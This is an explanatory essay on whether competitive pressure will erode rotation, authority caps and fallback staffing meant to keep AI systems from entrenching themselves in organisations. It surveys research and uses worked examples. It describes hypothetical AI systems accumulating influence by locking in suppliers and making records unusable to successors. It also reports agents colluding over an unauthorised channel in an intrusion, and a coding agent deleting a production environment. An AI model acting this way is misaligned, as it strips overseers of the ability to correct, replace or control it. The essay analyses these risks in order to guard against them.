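# Will competition erode limits on delegating authority to AI? Rotation, authority caps and fallback staffing

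## What rotation, authority caps and fallback staffing are meant to prevent

Organisations increasingly delegate work to AI systems, giving them the authority to decide or act on their behalf. Some may later find that they cannot take the work back. For example, a manufacturer might have handed its purchasing to an AI system three years ago. The system picks suppliers, negotiates prices, places orders and settles disputes over late deliveries. It holds a record of every supplier's habits, including which ones cut prices for early payment and which ones run short each August. Most of the company's buyers have left, the warehouse software expects orders in the system's format, and several suppliers have set up their own sales software to deal with it. The directors can legally switch the system off, but if they did, nobody at the company could place next week's orders.

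Nobody in this invented case has broken a rule. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a similar hypothetical, in which a defence ministry gives an AI system access to inventories, procurement, transport and budgets. The system pursues its efficiency targets, reroutes supplies based on its own threat assessments, and justifies its decisions well enough to satisfy its immediate overseers. Within six months the ministry can hardly override it without disrupting operations, and it discovers the damage only in combat, when forward positions run short. Bollinger and colleagues argue that today's AI systems already have the capabilities such a case would require, though they call their framework exploratory.

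### Influence without a takeover

Influence accumulation is the gradual growth of an AI system's lasting hold over decisions, resources or people, without any open seizure of power. Much of the hold comes from adjustments that people and other software make around the system. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) puts this into a simple formula:

m(t+1) = m(t) + δ · s(t)

Here s is the share of tasks that the system handles in a given period, m is how far the rest of the organisation has adapted to the system, and δ sets the speed of that adaptation. Redesigned dashboards, staff cuts and downstream tools that assume machine-made inputs all add to m. The formula is a stylised assumption rather than a measurement, and no term in it reduces m. Cutting s to zero stops m from growing but does not lower it, just as pausing the system does not bring back the manufacturer's buyers.

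An organisation in this position keeps its legal authority and its physical access to the off switch but has no workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a loss of effective control. This loss can occur even if the purchasing system's only aim is cheap and punctual supply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies.

A system with its own aims would have a reason to speed up the process. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a system used inside the AI company that built it might behave as expected for a long time while gaining access to computing power, data centres and the AI systems that will succeed it. A purchasing system would have more limited means, but it could favour suppliers whose software works only with its own, or keep its records in a form that no successor could easily use. A system would not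 have to aim at total control. The essay *Partial value takeover without world takeover* argues that an AI system with unusual values may do better by shifting human values a little, through writing and persuasion, than by risking everything on a small chance of ruling the world. People who notice such efforts could retrain or replace the system, but only while replacement is practical, and influence that nobody notices would go uncorrected.

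Influence can also build up across several cooperating systems. Suppose the manufacturer runs separate AI systems for purchasing, invoice checking and demand forecasting, and they begin approving one another's requests without proper checks. Removing any one of them would not end the pattern. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raised the possibility that copies of a misaligned system (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) could coordinate much better than human groups, and that systems with fairly different objectives might do so too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, likewise warn that groups of AI agents can gain collective capabilities that nobody authorized.

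*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts a real case of unsanctioned cooperation between AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly in isolation from one another. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up tasks. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode is good evidence that agents can cooperate without permission, but weak evidence about whether they accumulate influence, because these agents were in a test and did not hold standing roles in an organisation that had come to depend on them.

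### What each safeguard interrupts

An organisation can use rotation, authority caps and fallback staffing to prevent AI systems from accumulating influence. Each safeguard reduces output, speed or quality.

Rotation means replacing the AI system in a role on a schedule, whether or not it has done anything wrong. A purchasing system that will be replaced after twelve months has less time to shape the company around itself, and its successor can examine a supplier list it did not draw up. Human institutions do something similar when they move inspectors between firms or, in some countries, make companies change auditors. Rotation loses institutional knowledge, meaning what a worker or system has learned about one organisation and could not get from general training. It also brings a switching cost, the one-off expense and disruption of changing systems or suppliers.

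The knowledge and the influence are hard to separate. Bollinger and colleagues explain that agents working over long periods keep their accumulated experience in databases outside the model. A company that replaces the model but keeps the database preserves most of the knowledge, along with any slant the old system gave the record. If the company wipes the database, the new system has to relearn facts such as what suppliers charged last year.

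An authority cap keeps an AI system's scope from growing by setting a fixed limit on what it may decide, spend or change without human approval. Managers have similar signing limits, above which they need a director's signature. For AI agents, the cap can be built into the software around the model, which Reid and colleagues call the harness. This software can hold an action at a checkpoint until a person approves it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends a related security principle, least privilege, under which an agent never holds more permissions than its task needs. It also recommends stricter limits for actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

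Authority caps are meant to prevent actions like one that Bollinger and colleagues describe from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix, and it deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, taking a service down for 13 hours. The agent didn't accumulate influence in that case, but a limit that stops one drastic step can also stop a system from widening its remit one convenient step at a time. Caps also make a system less useful by slowing it down. An order above the cap has to wait for a signature, and a discount may expire in the meantime.

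Fallback staffing means keeping enough trained people to run a function if the organisation withdraws the AI system. It keeps the organisation from depending on that system, much as an airline's reserve crews keep a flight from depending on one pilot's health. Its cost is the salaries of people whose skills the company does not need on most days. Salaries alone may not be enough, because people who stop doing a task get worse at it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that they may also lose the ability to judge whether someone else has done it well. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) concludes that an institution preserves human capacity only if it treats that capacity as part of the system it maintains. For the manufacturer, this would mean having buyers who regularly place real orders.

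The safeguards also depend on one another. Rotation needs people who can run purchasing during the change, since without them the directors will postpone the replacement whenever it falls in a busy month. Caps need approvers who understand what they are approving. Once the last experienced buyer has gone, a director can check the arithmetic of an order but has little idea whether the supplier was a sensible choice. Fallback staffing needs caps because four people can stay ready to run purchasing, but they cannot also cover the pricing and logistics that an uncapped system has taken over. Each scheduled replacement also lets the standby buyers rehearse, which fits the advice in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* to combine fallback systems and retained expertise with tested transition procedures.

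### Rotation as a measure against collusion

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose rotation for AI directly, but to prevent a different danger, collusion. This is cooperation among agents that breaks the rules or harms others, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. They sort measures against human collusion into five groups and look for an AI counterpart to each. Fines and debarment become loss of tools, exclusion from the network or penalties in an agent's training signal. Leniency for the first cartel member to confess becomes immunity for the first agent that reports the others. Audits become activity logs and dedicated overseer agents, and sealed-bid auctions become one-shot interactions in which no agent can see what the others are doing.

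Staff rotation belongs to their fifth group, governance. Agencies rotate regulators because long contact with an industry can lead them to adopt its outlook without noticing. Idowu and colleagues apply this to AI by rotating the model version, the partners an agent interacts with, and the oversight arrangements. An operator might retrain agents on fresh data, move them between pools of tasks, and replace overseer agents before the overseers become tuned to familiar patterns of collusion. The reasoning is that collusion needs stability, because agents must meet repeatedly to learn that cooperation benefits them. In the manufacturer's case, rotating partners would keep the same purchasing system and invoice checker from working together for years.

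The proposal remains untested as a remedy for influence accumulation. Idowu and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly conceptual and do not test the full range of measures experimentally. The studies they cite concern related measures. In one simulation, a penalty on above-average prices drove collusion between pricing agents towards zero, and another study found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and they were more varied. Collusion also differs from influence accumulation. A lone purchasing system colludes with nobody and stays in place because the company depends on it, and changing the system's partners does not reduce that dependence.

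Another difficulty they raise about sanctions also applies to rotation. Developers can copy or slightly alter a model with almost no effort or expense, so a sanctioned "Model A" might return as "Model A.1" with one per cent of its parameters shifted. There is no accepted standard for when an altered model counts as a new one, a question that does not arise with human inspectors. A company that moves from one version of a model to the next may therefore satisfy its rotation rule while keeping most of the dispositions the rule is meant to interrupt. Törnberg argues more generally that we cannot assume principles from human institutions will work for AI agents, and regards their effect as an open empirical question.

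### Who pays and who benefits

An organisation that uses these safeguards bears the burden immediately, but any benefit comes later and is shared with others. Bollinger and colleagues count suppliers, partners and the general public among those an entrenched system can harm.

An example with invented figures shows how this skews the decision. Suppose two standby buyers cost the manufacturer $200,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a purchasing collapse that would do $50 million of damage by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $500,000 a year, well above the buyers' pay. But if the company would bear only a third of the damage, its own expected benefit is about $167,000, and a finance director who considers only that figure will let them go. Delay reduces the benefit further, since the company gives less weight to a loss five years away than to a salary due this month. Uncertainty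 may skew the decision most, because nobody can verify the one-percentage-point reduction in risk, while the $200,000 is a known expense.

In discussing how populations of AI agents might sustain work such as reviewing, Törnberg describes the general problem that contributions benefit the group but burden the individual who makes them. The same imbalance appears in the cost function that *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* assigns to an organisation. The function adds up human review effort, the volume of AI-handled tasks and the losses from delay, but has no term for how hard the arrangement would be to reverse later.

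People who accept this asymmetry still disagree about where it leads. Some expect competitive erosion, in which a safeguard weakens because those who keep it fall behind those who don't. Others expect organisations to keep the safeguards that are worth their cost, as the manufacturer would if it bore half the damage, or $250,000. A third group would rely only on a commitment device, such as a law or a contract with an outside party, that makes it costly or impossible to abandon a safeguard later.

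### Three ways a safeguard ends

Formal repeal is the most visible way for these limits to end. The manufacturer's board votes to abolish the spending cap or eliminate the standby buyers' positions, and the minutes record the date and usually the reason.

Growing exemptions shrink what the rule covers while leaving it in force. The board might exempt emergency repairs from a $50,000-per-order cap, then repeat orders from approved suppliers, and then all orders from suppliers the system itself has approved. Each exemption has a sound business case. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* predicts that limits will weaken this way, through "small, individually reasonable steps". Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching procurement records for contract changes that gradually widen a system's scope.

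Hollow compliance means keeping a safeguard on paper after it has stopped limiting anything. A cap becomes hollow when the approver signs whatever appears on the screen. Tomašev and colleagues describe how this can happen without bad faith, because people who receive approval requests too often start approving them by habit and keep nominal authority over decisions they no longer examine. A stricter cap can therefore become hollow sooner than a loose one because it generates more requests. Rotation becomes hollow when the company replaces one version of a model with the next and passes on the same database, and fallback staffing becomes hollow when the standby buyers have not placed an order for two years. Sociologists have long observed that formal structures in human organisations can drift away from actual practice, and Törnberg applies this finding to the design of institutions for AI.

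How a safeguard ends determines what evidence it leaves. A survey of company policies would reveal repeal, but it would miss many exemptions unless it also measured what share of spending still falls under the cap. Hollow compliance produces the same paperwork as real compliance, so an investigator would have to check what people do, such as how often approvers refuse a request or whether the standby buyers have recently run purchasing for a week with the system switched off.

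## The case that competition will remove these safeguards

People who expect competition to erode these safeguards think this will happen even to managers who understand influence accumulation. On this view, such managers would gladly keep rotation, authority caps and fallback staffing if every rival did the same, but will give them up gradually because some rivals won't.

### Pressure on firms and on states

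Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies to delegate to AI systems because the systems will make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A company gets that advantage only where it lets the system act, and loses some of it whenever an order waits for a person's signature. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede substantial control, possibly so far that they can no longer compete.

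Fallback staffing faces extra pressure because it relies on human labour. Training an expert takes years, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power. Investors will tend to favour businesses that can expand without hiring. Employers also have to meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and Kulveit and colleagues see few equivalent burdens on AI systems. A standby buyer therefore costs the manufacturer more than a salary, while the AI system now doing the buyer's old job adds little of that extra expense.

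The expectation of automation can weaken fallback staffing years before any system is ready, an effect Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose the manufacturer spends $90,000 to train a buyer, who then saves it $30,000 a year. The training pays for itself after three years. If the directors expect to automate purchasing in two years, they will train nobody, and sensible graduates will choose another trade. If the new system arrives late, the company will be short of buyers and even keener to automate.

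Governments face similar incentives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country relying on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to one that gives AI systems more power. They quote a 2024 article in which MacInnes and co-authors make a general claim about competing states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Rulers also have domestic reasons to automate. Software can administer rules cheaply around the clock, and an AI system under a government's control does not build its own power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

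This claim allows for short-run exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper in which Allan Dafoe argues that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even when everyone is temporarily free to make uncompetitive choices. A few companies keeping strict caps for several years would therefore not refute the claim. This makes it harder to test, since its supporters can always reply that competitive pressure has not yet had time to work.

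### From a clean record to an expensive off switch

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how these checks might disappear, in a story he labels hypothetical and speculative. Human overseers begin by reviewing an AI system's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company removes the review to be more efficient. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones. For example, if the system has produced good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year, the company may find it simpler to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. Open-ended tasks require wider permissions, so the company may give the system access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. In this story, companies and countries that resist these changes lose out to those that adopt them.

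The company in this story infers too much from a clean record. If the months are independent, twelve without a failure are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a monthly chance of failure as high as 22 per cent. A clean record is even weaker evidence about whether the system is accumulating influence, because reviewers would find nothing to correct in a purchasing system that entrenched itself while buying well. It is still believable that managers would behave this way, because the reviewers, like the standby buyers, are a known expense with an unproven benefit.

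Hendrycks also describes a selection effect among AI systems that matters for rotation. He imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and another so tightly integrated into daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient. Managers are more likely to switch off the first, so the second stays in use. A strict rotation schedule would prevent this effect because both systems would be replaced on schedule. But suppose the manufacturer lets departments postpone any replacement that would disrupt their work. The purchasing system would then stay in place while the system that drafts the staff newsletter was replaced on time. After a few years, rotation would apply only to systems that never had much influence.

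*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that competition would make it too damaging to take back decisions delegated to AI. Once AI systems set the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up, and they hand over more decisions. People lose the skills they would need to take command again. As livelihoods come to depend on the systems, shutting them down does more harm, and the paper compares them to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense losses. It argues that governments would likewise keep AI in their armed forces because withdrawing it would leave those forces outmatched.

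If an AI system becomes harder to switch off as a company depends on it more, each delay makes another more likely. A replacement that disrupts the manufacturer's work for a week in the first year might disrupt it for a month in the fifth, so directors who postponed it once have a better reason to postpone it again. The safeguards are then easiest to run early on, when the system does little and the danger looks remote.

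### Selection and imitation

Competition could remove a safeguard through selection, if the firms that keep it shrink, or through imitation, if their managers copy rivals that lack it. The arguments above use both mechanisms, often in the same paragraph, but the two work at different speeds and need different conditions.

Competition can remove safeguards through selection, even if no firm changes its mind about them. Careful firms keep their safeguards but lose customers and investment, and account for less of the economy each year. Kulveit and colleagues describe this when they write that those who do not resist the pressure will eventually displace those who do. The speed depends on how much the safeguards cost, and selection alone would take a long time to remove a cheap one. Suppose two firms of equal size grow only by reinvesting profits, at 8 per cent a year without safeguards and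 7 per cent with them. After ten years the careful firm still has nearly 48 per cent of their combined business. If profits are thinner and the safeguards more expensive, so that the growth rates are 6 and 1 per cent, its share falls to 38 per cent.

Imitation can spread a practice within a single budget round, without any firm having to shrink. Hendrycks expects corporations with less capable AI designs to copy more capable ones, and cites web browsers as an example of the general pattern. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and more reliable browsers, chiefly Google's Chrome. Microsoft survived, and its next browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Managers could copy a rival's approach to delegation just as readily. According to a profile of *Gradual Disempowerment* by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the first firms to hand decisions to AI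 would experience success rather than a loss of power, and their competitors would follow.

Managers who copy a rival may misjudge why it succeeded. A rival that abolished its spending cap and then grew quickly may have grown because of a new product, or it may have taken on a risk that has not yet caused losses. Managers copy what appears to work, but the benefit of a safeguard is mostly harm that does not happen. Imitation could therefore remove safeguards that selection would have left in place, including cheap ones and ones that save more than they cost over twenty years.

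Trading partners can add to the pressure. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) in which companies automate internally to operate faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. The manufacturer's suppliers already have sales software that answers within seconds. If they start offering their best prices to buyers who reply equally fast, the authority cap will make the company pay more on every order that needs a signature, even if none of its direct competitors has changed anything.

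### Two firms and a market worth 100

Two well-informed firms could both drop their safeguards even if both would prefer that neither did. In an invented example, two firms share a market worth 100 equally, and safeguards cost each of them 5. A firm that drops its safeguards while the other keeps them takes 10 of the other's business. Each firm that drops its safeguards also creates a risk, such as a failure that damages customers' trust in the whole industry, with an expected loss of 4 for each of the two firms.

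| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 31, B gets 56 |
| **A drops them** | A gets 56, B gets 31 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

If A and B both keep the safeguards, each earns 50 − 5 = 45. If only A drops them, A earns 50 + 10 − 4 = 56 and B earns 50 − 5 − 10 − 4 = 31. If both drop them, neither takes business from the other, and each earns 50 − 4 − 4 = 42.

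Firm A gains 11 by dropping its safeguards whatever B does, since it moves from 45 to 56 if B keeps them and from 31 to 42 if B has dropped them. B's position is identical. Both therefore drop the safeguards and earn 42 each, although both would have earned 45 by keeping them. Write c for the cost of the safeguards, t for the business a firm takes by dropping them, and h for the expected loss that each firm's decision imposes on both. The trap closes when two conditions hold:

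h < c + t (dropping pays for each firm)

c < 2h (both firms are worse off once both have dropped)

Both conditions hold here, because 4 is less than 5 + 10 and 5 is less than 2 × 4. With c at 5 and t at 10, the trap exists for any h between 2.5 and 15. Below 2.5, the safeguards cost the two firms more than they save them, and above 15, each firm keeps them out of self-interest. Fiercer rivalry raises t and therefore the upper limit. The business taken does not affect the second condition, because neither firm ends up with the other's customers when both drop their safeguards.

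In most years, the damage would not appear in the firms' accounts. Suppose the expected loss of 4 comes from a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure that costs each firm 80. When both have dropped their safeguards, about nine years in ten pass without a failure, and in those years each firm reports a profit of 50, compared with 45 if both had kept them. Directors who judge the decision by a typical year will conclude that it was right, although average profit has fallen by 3. Competing firms in other industries will see the same encouraging figures.

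The example also separates two causes that people often treat as one. Firm A drops its safeguards partly to win business from B and partly because it ignores the loss it imposes on B. A would keep the safeguards only if both causes were removed. If no customers moved, A would still gain 1 by dropping them, since it saves 5 and loses 4. If customers did move but A counted B's loss as its own, it would still gain 7.

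*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also separates the effect of rivalry from that of indifference to other people's losses, using a much fuller model of companies racing to develop advanced AI. With three competing companies, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Removing the contest for commercial leadership first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if a full-speed race carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 69 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. Removing the contest closes less of the gap if each company is first made to count the whole hazard it creates. Gan took the main inputs from a published scenario and calls them illustrative, and the model concerns the speed of AI development, not how much authority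 an ordinary company delegates. Still, the results suggest that rivalry for customers may matter more than indifference to other people's losses.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains an early formal model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

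A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out the assumption that a disaster harms every competitor equally.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

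s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en)

The formula applies when μ is less than en. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety.

When enmity (e) and μ both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because differences in capability then decide the race and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

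Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A leader far ahead of its nearest rival can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Adding teams increases the risk in most versions of the model, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal.

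Delegation resembles the race in that an organisation's performance with AI is roughly what the system could do without safeguards, minus the usefulness lost to them, much as a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. But the manufacturer's competition is ongoing, so a company that loses some orders this quarter keeps its other customers and can adjust its spending cap next quarter, whereas a losing team in the race has no second chance. The model therefore probably exaggerates the pressure on most organisations that delegate work. It fits best where one early lead would settle the contest, as a trading firm or an army might fear.

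### What the argument needs to be true

This case rests on argument and modelling rather than measurement. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and do not estimate how much business a closely supervised company would lose. Hendrycks's account of vanishing oversight is a story, and Armstrong and colleagues chose their assumptions for simplicity. 80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously but says the likelihood of the various scenarios feels very uncertain. The reasoning is sound if its premises hold, but three of them are open to doubt: that safeguards cost a lot relative to profit margins, that rivals are not required to keep them, and that the harm falls mostly on others.

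The manufacturer's safeguards may be too cheap to matter. If it sells $400 million of goods a year at a 5 per cent margin, its two standby buyers cost $200,000, or 1 per cent of its $20 million profit. That is too little for a competitor to drive it out of business. An authority cap could cost far more in work that depends on speed. A securities trader that waits for a signature before each transaction cannot stay in business. Competition should therefore erode safeguards unevenly, removing caps first from fast work and leaving fallback staffing longest where salaries are a small part of expenses.

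A defender of the view would answer that these small losses will grow. While AI systems make frequent mistakes, a firm loses little by capping their authority, because somebody has to check the work anyway. As the systems improve, each hour an order waits for approval wastes more, and the approver catches fewer errors. Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits on AI usually sacrifice some value and that the temptation to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, so they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. I find no easy reply to this in the example above, where raising c from 5 to 7 leaves both firms in the trap and gives each a stronger reason to enter it.

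Once c exceeds 8, the safeguards cost the two firms more than they save, and only outsiders still have a reason to want them.

The argument also assumes that rivals are free to drop safeguards that a careful firm keeps. If both firms in the example must keep their safeguards, each earns 45 and neither loses customers to the other. A penalty for dropping safeguards could have the same effect. Restraint by one firm alone is less effective. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace that would suit all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented economic and global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle he describes. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that national rules would be enough, because countries that forgo the gains from AI could end up poorer than those that don't.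 They also warn that relying on the state may only shift the burden to another institution under pressure.

The last premise concerns who suffers when a safeguard is missing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models firms that divide a market in proportion to their speed, but a firm that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose that dropping precautions doubles a firm's speed, raising its share against a careful rival from a half to two thirds. Leaving aside the money saved on precautions, dropping them raises the firm's expected earnings only if the chance of being found out is below one in four.

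Two more recent papers study a race in which a company can ruin itself by being careless. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a company advances 1 step in a round if it plays safe and 1.5 if it plays unsafe, and the leader at the end wins a prize of 100. Each unsafe round adds to the company's own risk of a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates expected payoffs in what appears to be the same game, for companies that play either safe or unsafe throughout. Two safe companies can expect 59 each. An unsafe company with a safe rival can expect 121.6 multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback, so it does better than it would by playing safe only if its risk is below about 51.5 per cent. Above about 92.1 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both companies to play safe. Between those figures, each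 company does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to play safe or for both to play unsafe.

A company in that middle range would keep its safeguards if it trusted its rival to do the same, which leaves more room for restraint than the two-firm example does. But the prize for winning is so large that caution would be stable only if a company faced a more than 50% chance of ruin.

Influence accumulation only partly fits the premise about harm. If the manufacturer's purchasing system fails and nobody can place next week's orders, the manufacturer suffers first and probably most, so its directors have a selfish reason to keep their purchasing staff. The argument that competition will erode safeguards is stronger where the damage spreads beyond the organisation that caused it, as it would if a bank's entrenched system failed and froze payments for other banks' customers.

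## The case that organisations will keep the safeguards worth their cost

Self-interest would lead the manufacturer's directors to keep some purchasing staff, and it should also make them want an AI system they can correct, replace or do without. People who expect organisations to keep rotation, authority caps and fallback staffing think this self-interest will usually be enough reason to do so. They expect organisations to drop some safeguards, but mainly those that cost more than they are worth.

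### Why owners would pay for control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case of this kind in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a powerful technology that people can control by largely familiar means. They expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep control of AI, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. They think companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but that the risks will discourage them from giving up too much control.

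They concede that if a person has to approve every action, either the approver stops really checking or the company loses out to a less safe competitor. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight, and list many cheaper ones. Auditors can examine a system periodically, and monitoring software can call a person only when something looks unusual. A circuit breaker can stop operations when a measure passes a set threshold, and designers can make actions reversible.

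The manufacturer could apply several of these at once. It might let the purchasing system place orders below $50,000 by itself, halt all purchasing if average prices rise by 5 per cent in a week, and require a cancellation period in every new supply contract. Only a few orders a month would then wait for a signature. How much a safeguard reduces the system's usefulness depends partly on how the safeguard is designed, and in the two-firm example, a lighter safeguard would give a careless rival less of an advantage.

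Being able to switch suppliers also helps a company negotiate. Suppose the manufacturer pays $1 million a year for its purchasing system, and an equally good competitor would charge the same. If switching would cost $3 million, the current supplier can add almost $1 million a year to a three-year contract before the manufacturer would do better to leave. If the company keeps its records in a common format and rehearses the change, switching might cost only $600,000, and the supplier could add no more than about $200,000 a year. The difference of roughly $800,000 a year would pay for a lot of rehearsal. However, a company can benefit from the threat of switching for years without carrying it out, so this is a reason to stay able to switch, not to rotate suppliers. Nor is it a reason to keep human buyers, since a second AI supplier is enough to make the threat credible.

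Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers now monitor machines and respond to breakdowns. That would keep people working closely with the systems, but it might not preserve fallback staffing, because someone who monitors a purchasing system all day may never negotiate a price.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that caution helps a company commercially comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for cautious deployment, had the best safety results and pulled ahead of Cruise, which expanded more aggressively and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though they leave open how much its approach will hurt it. They think safety helped cause these outcomes. But four companies are a small sample,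 and Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. The example shows that caution can help a company when regulators can shut down a careless one, but not that customers alone would reward it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom are extremely common in industrial history, citing American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. Companies in these industries could pass the cost of poor safety on to others until regulation made them bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more heavily on these algorithms. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their essay excludes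 military AI.

### Whether the people in charge would notice

Like customers and regulators, directors, shareholders and ministers might resist a loss of control, because they generally want to keep their power. Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* use this point against its prediction that competition will leave people powerless. They argue that a board can delegate every purchasing decision and still decide who receives the profits. Similarly, an investor with shares in forty companies knows little about how any of them works, but still collects dividends and can vote against a board.

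AI might also help owners protect themselves. Before approving a new arrangement, a director could ask a capable and honest AI system whether the board could still reverse it in five years. If the answer was no, the board's interest in keeping control would be reason enough to choose something else, even without an agreement with competitors or any concern for the public.

The strength of this argument depends on whether staying in control costs something once or every year. A careful company that gives up 5 per cent of its size to set up its safeguards, and then grows as fast as its rivals, will always be 5 per cent smaller than it might have been, which it can survive. If the safeguards instead slow its growth from 8 to 7 per cent every year, as in the earlier comparison, it will be 24 per cent smaller after thirty years. Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* tend to have one-off costs in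 mind, such as a delay while developers make sure that a system follows its owner's instructions. The three safeguards mostly impose recurring costs, because standby buyers draw salaries every year and every scheduled replacement brings another switching cost.

People who find *Gradual Disempowerment* convincing also doubt that leaders are so free to choose. A chief executive who slows the company's growth may lose the job to someone who won't. And if a rival's AI systems can settle in seconds what a board discusses for a week, asking for advice and then thinking it over puts a company at a disadvantage.

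In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the assumption, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that people will control AI systems because they own them. He expects many owners to let their systems act autonomously, for the same competitive reasons that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives. He also thinks employers will probably replace human overseers who cannot follow the decisions and hold everything up by arguing. Like the critics, Mowshowitz argues from incentives, and he does not estimate how much efficiency an owner would give up by staying involved.

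The two sides are partly arguing about different losses. The manufacturer's founder could keep all the shares and spend the profits as she likes while a purchasing system that nobody can replace runs the supply chain. She would still have the power that the critics think people will defend, but the company would have lost the ability to replace the system, which the safeguards were meant to protect. The safeguards could therefore disappear even if the critics are right that human owners will stay rich and influential.

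Owners also have to recognise the problem, and some organisations may have lost that ability before they bought any AI. If the manufacturer had already closed its internal audit department and judged purchasing only by the cost per order, it would probably delegate faster and notice problems later. An AI adviser might not make up for this, because a director who dislikes reopening old decisions can tell an obedient adviser to leave them alone.

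Slow adoption would give owners more time to notice what they are giving up. Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and defended it again in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, where they argue that new AI capabilities take time to affect the economy because companies must build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. They acknowledge that this delay does not protect against criminals, who can misuse AI without reorganising anything. It does apply when an AI system gains influence inside a company, because the company comes to depend on a purchasing system, for example, only as it reorganises its work around it. If that takes three years, the directors have three annual budgets in which to review the arrangement.

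### When an authority cap should rise

Organisations should relax some safeguards over time. A company that limits a new buyer to small orders normally raises the limit as the buyer gains experience, and it could reasonably do the same for an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to earn important roles by first proving themselves in less important ones. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with larger decisions.

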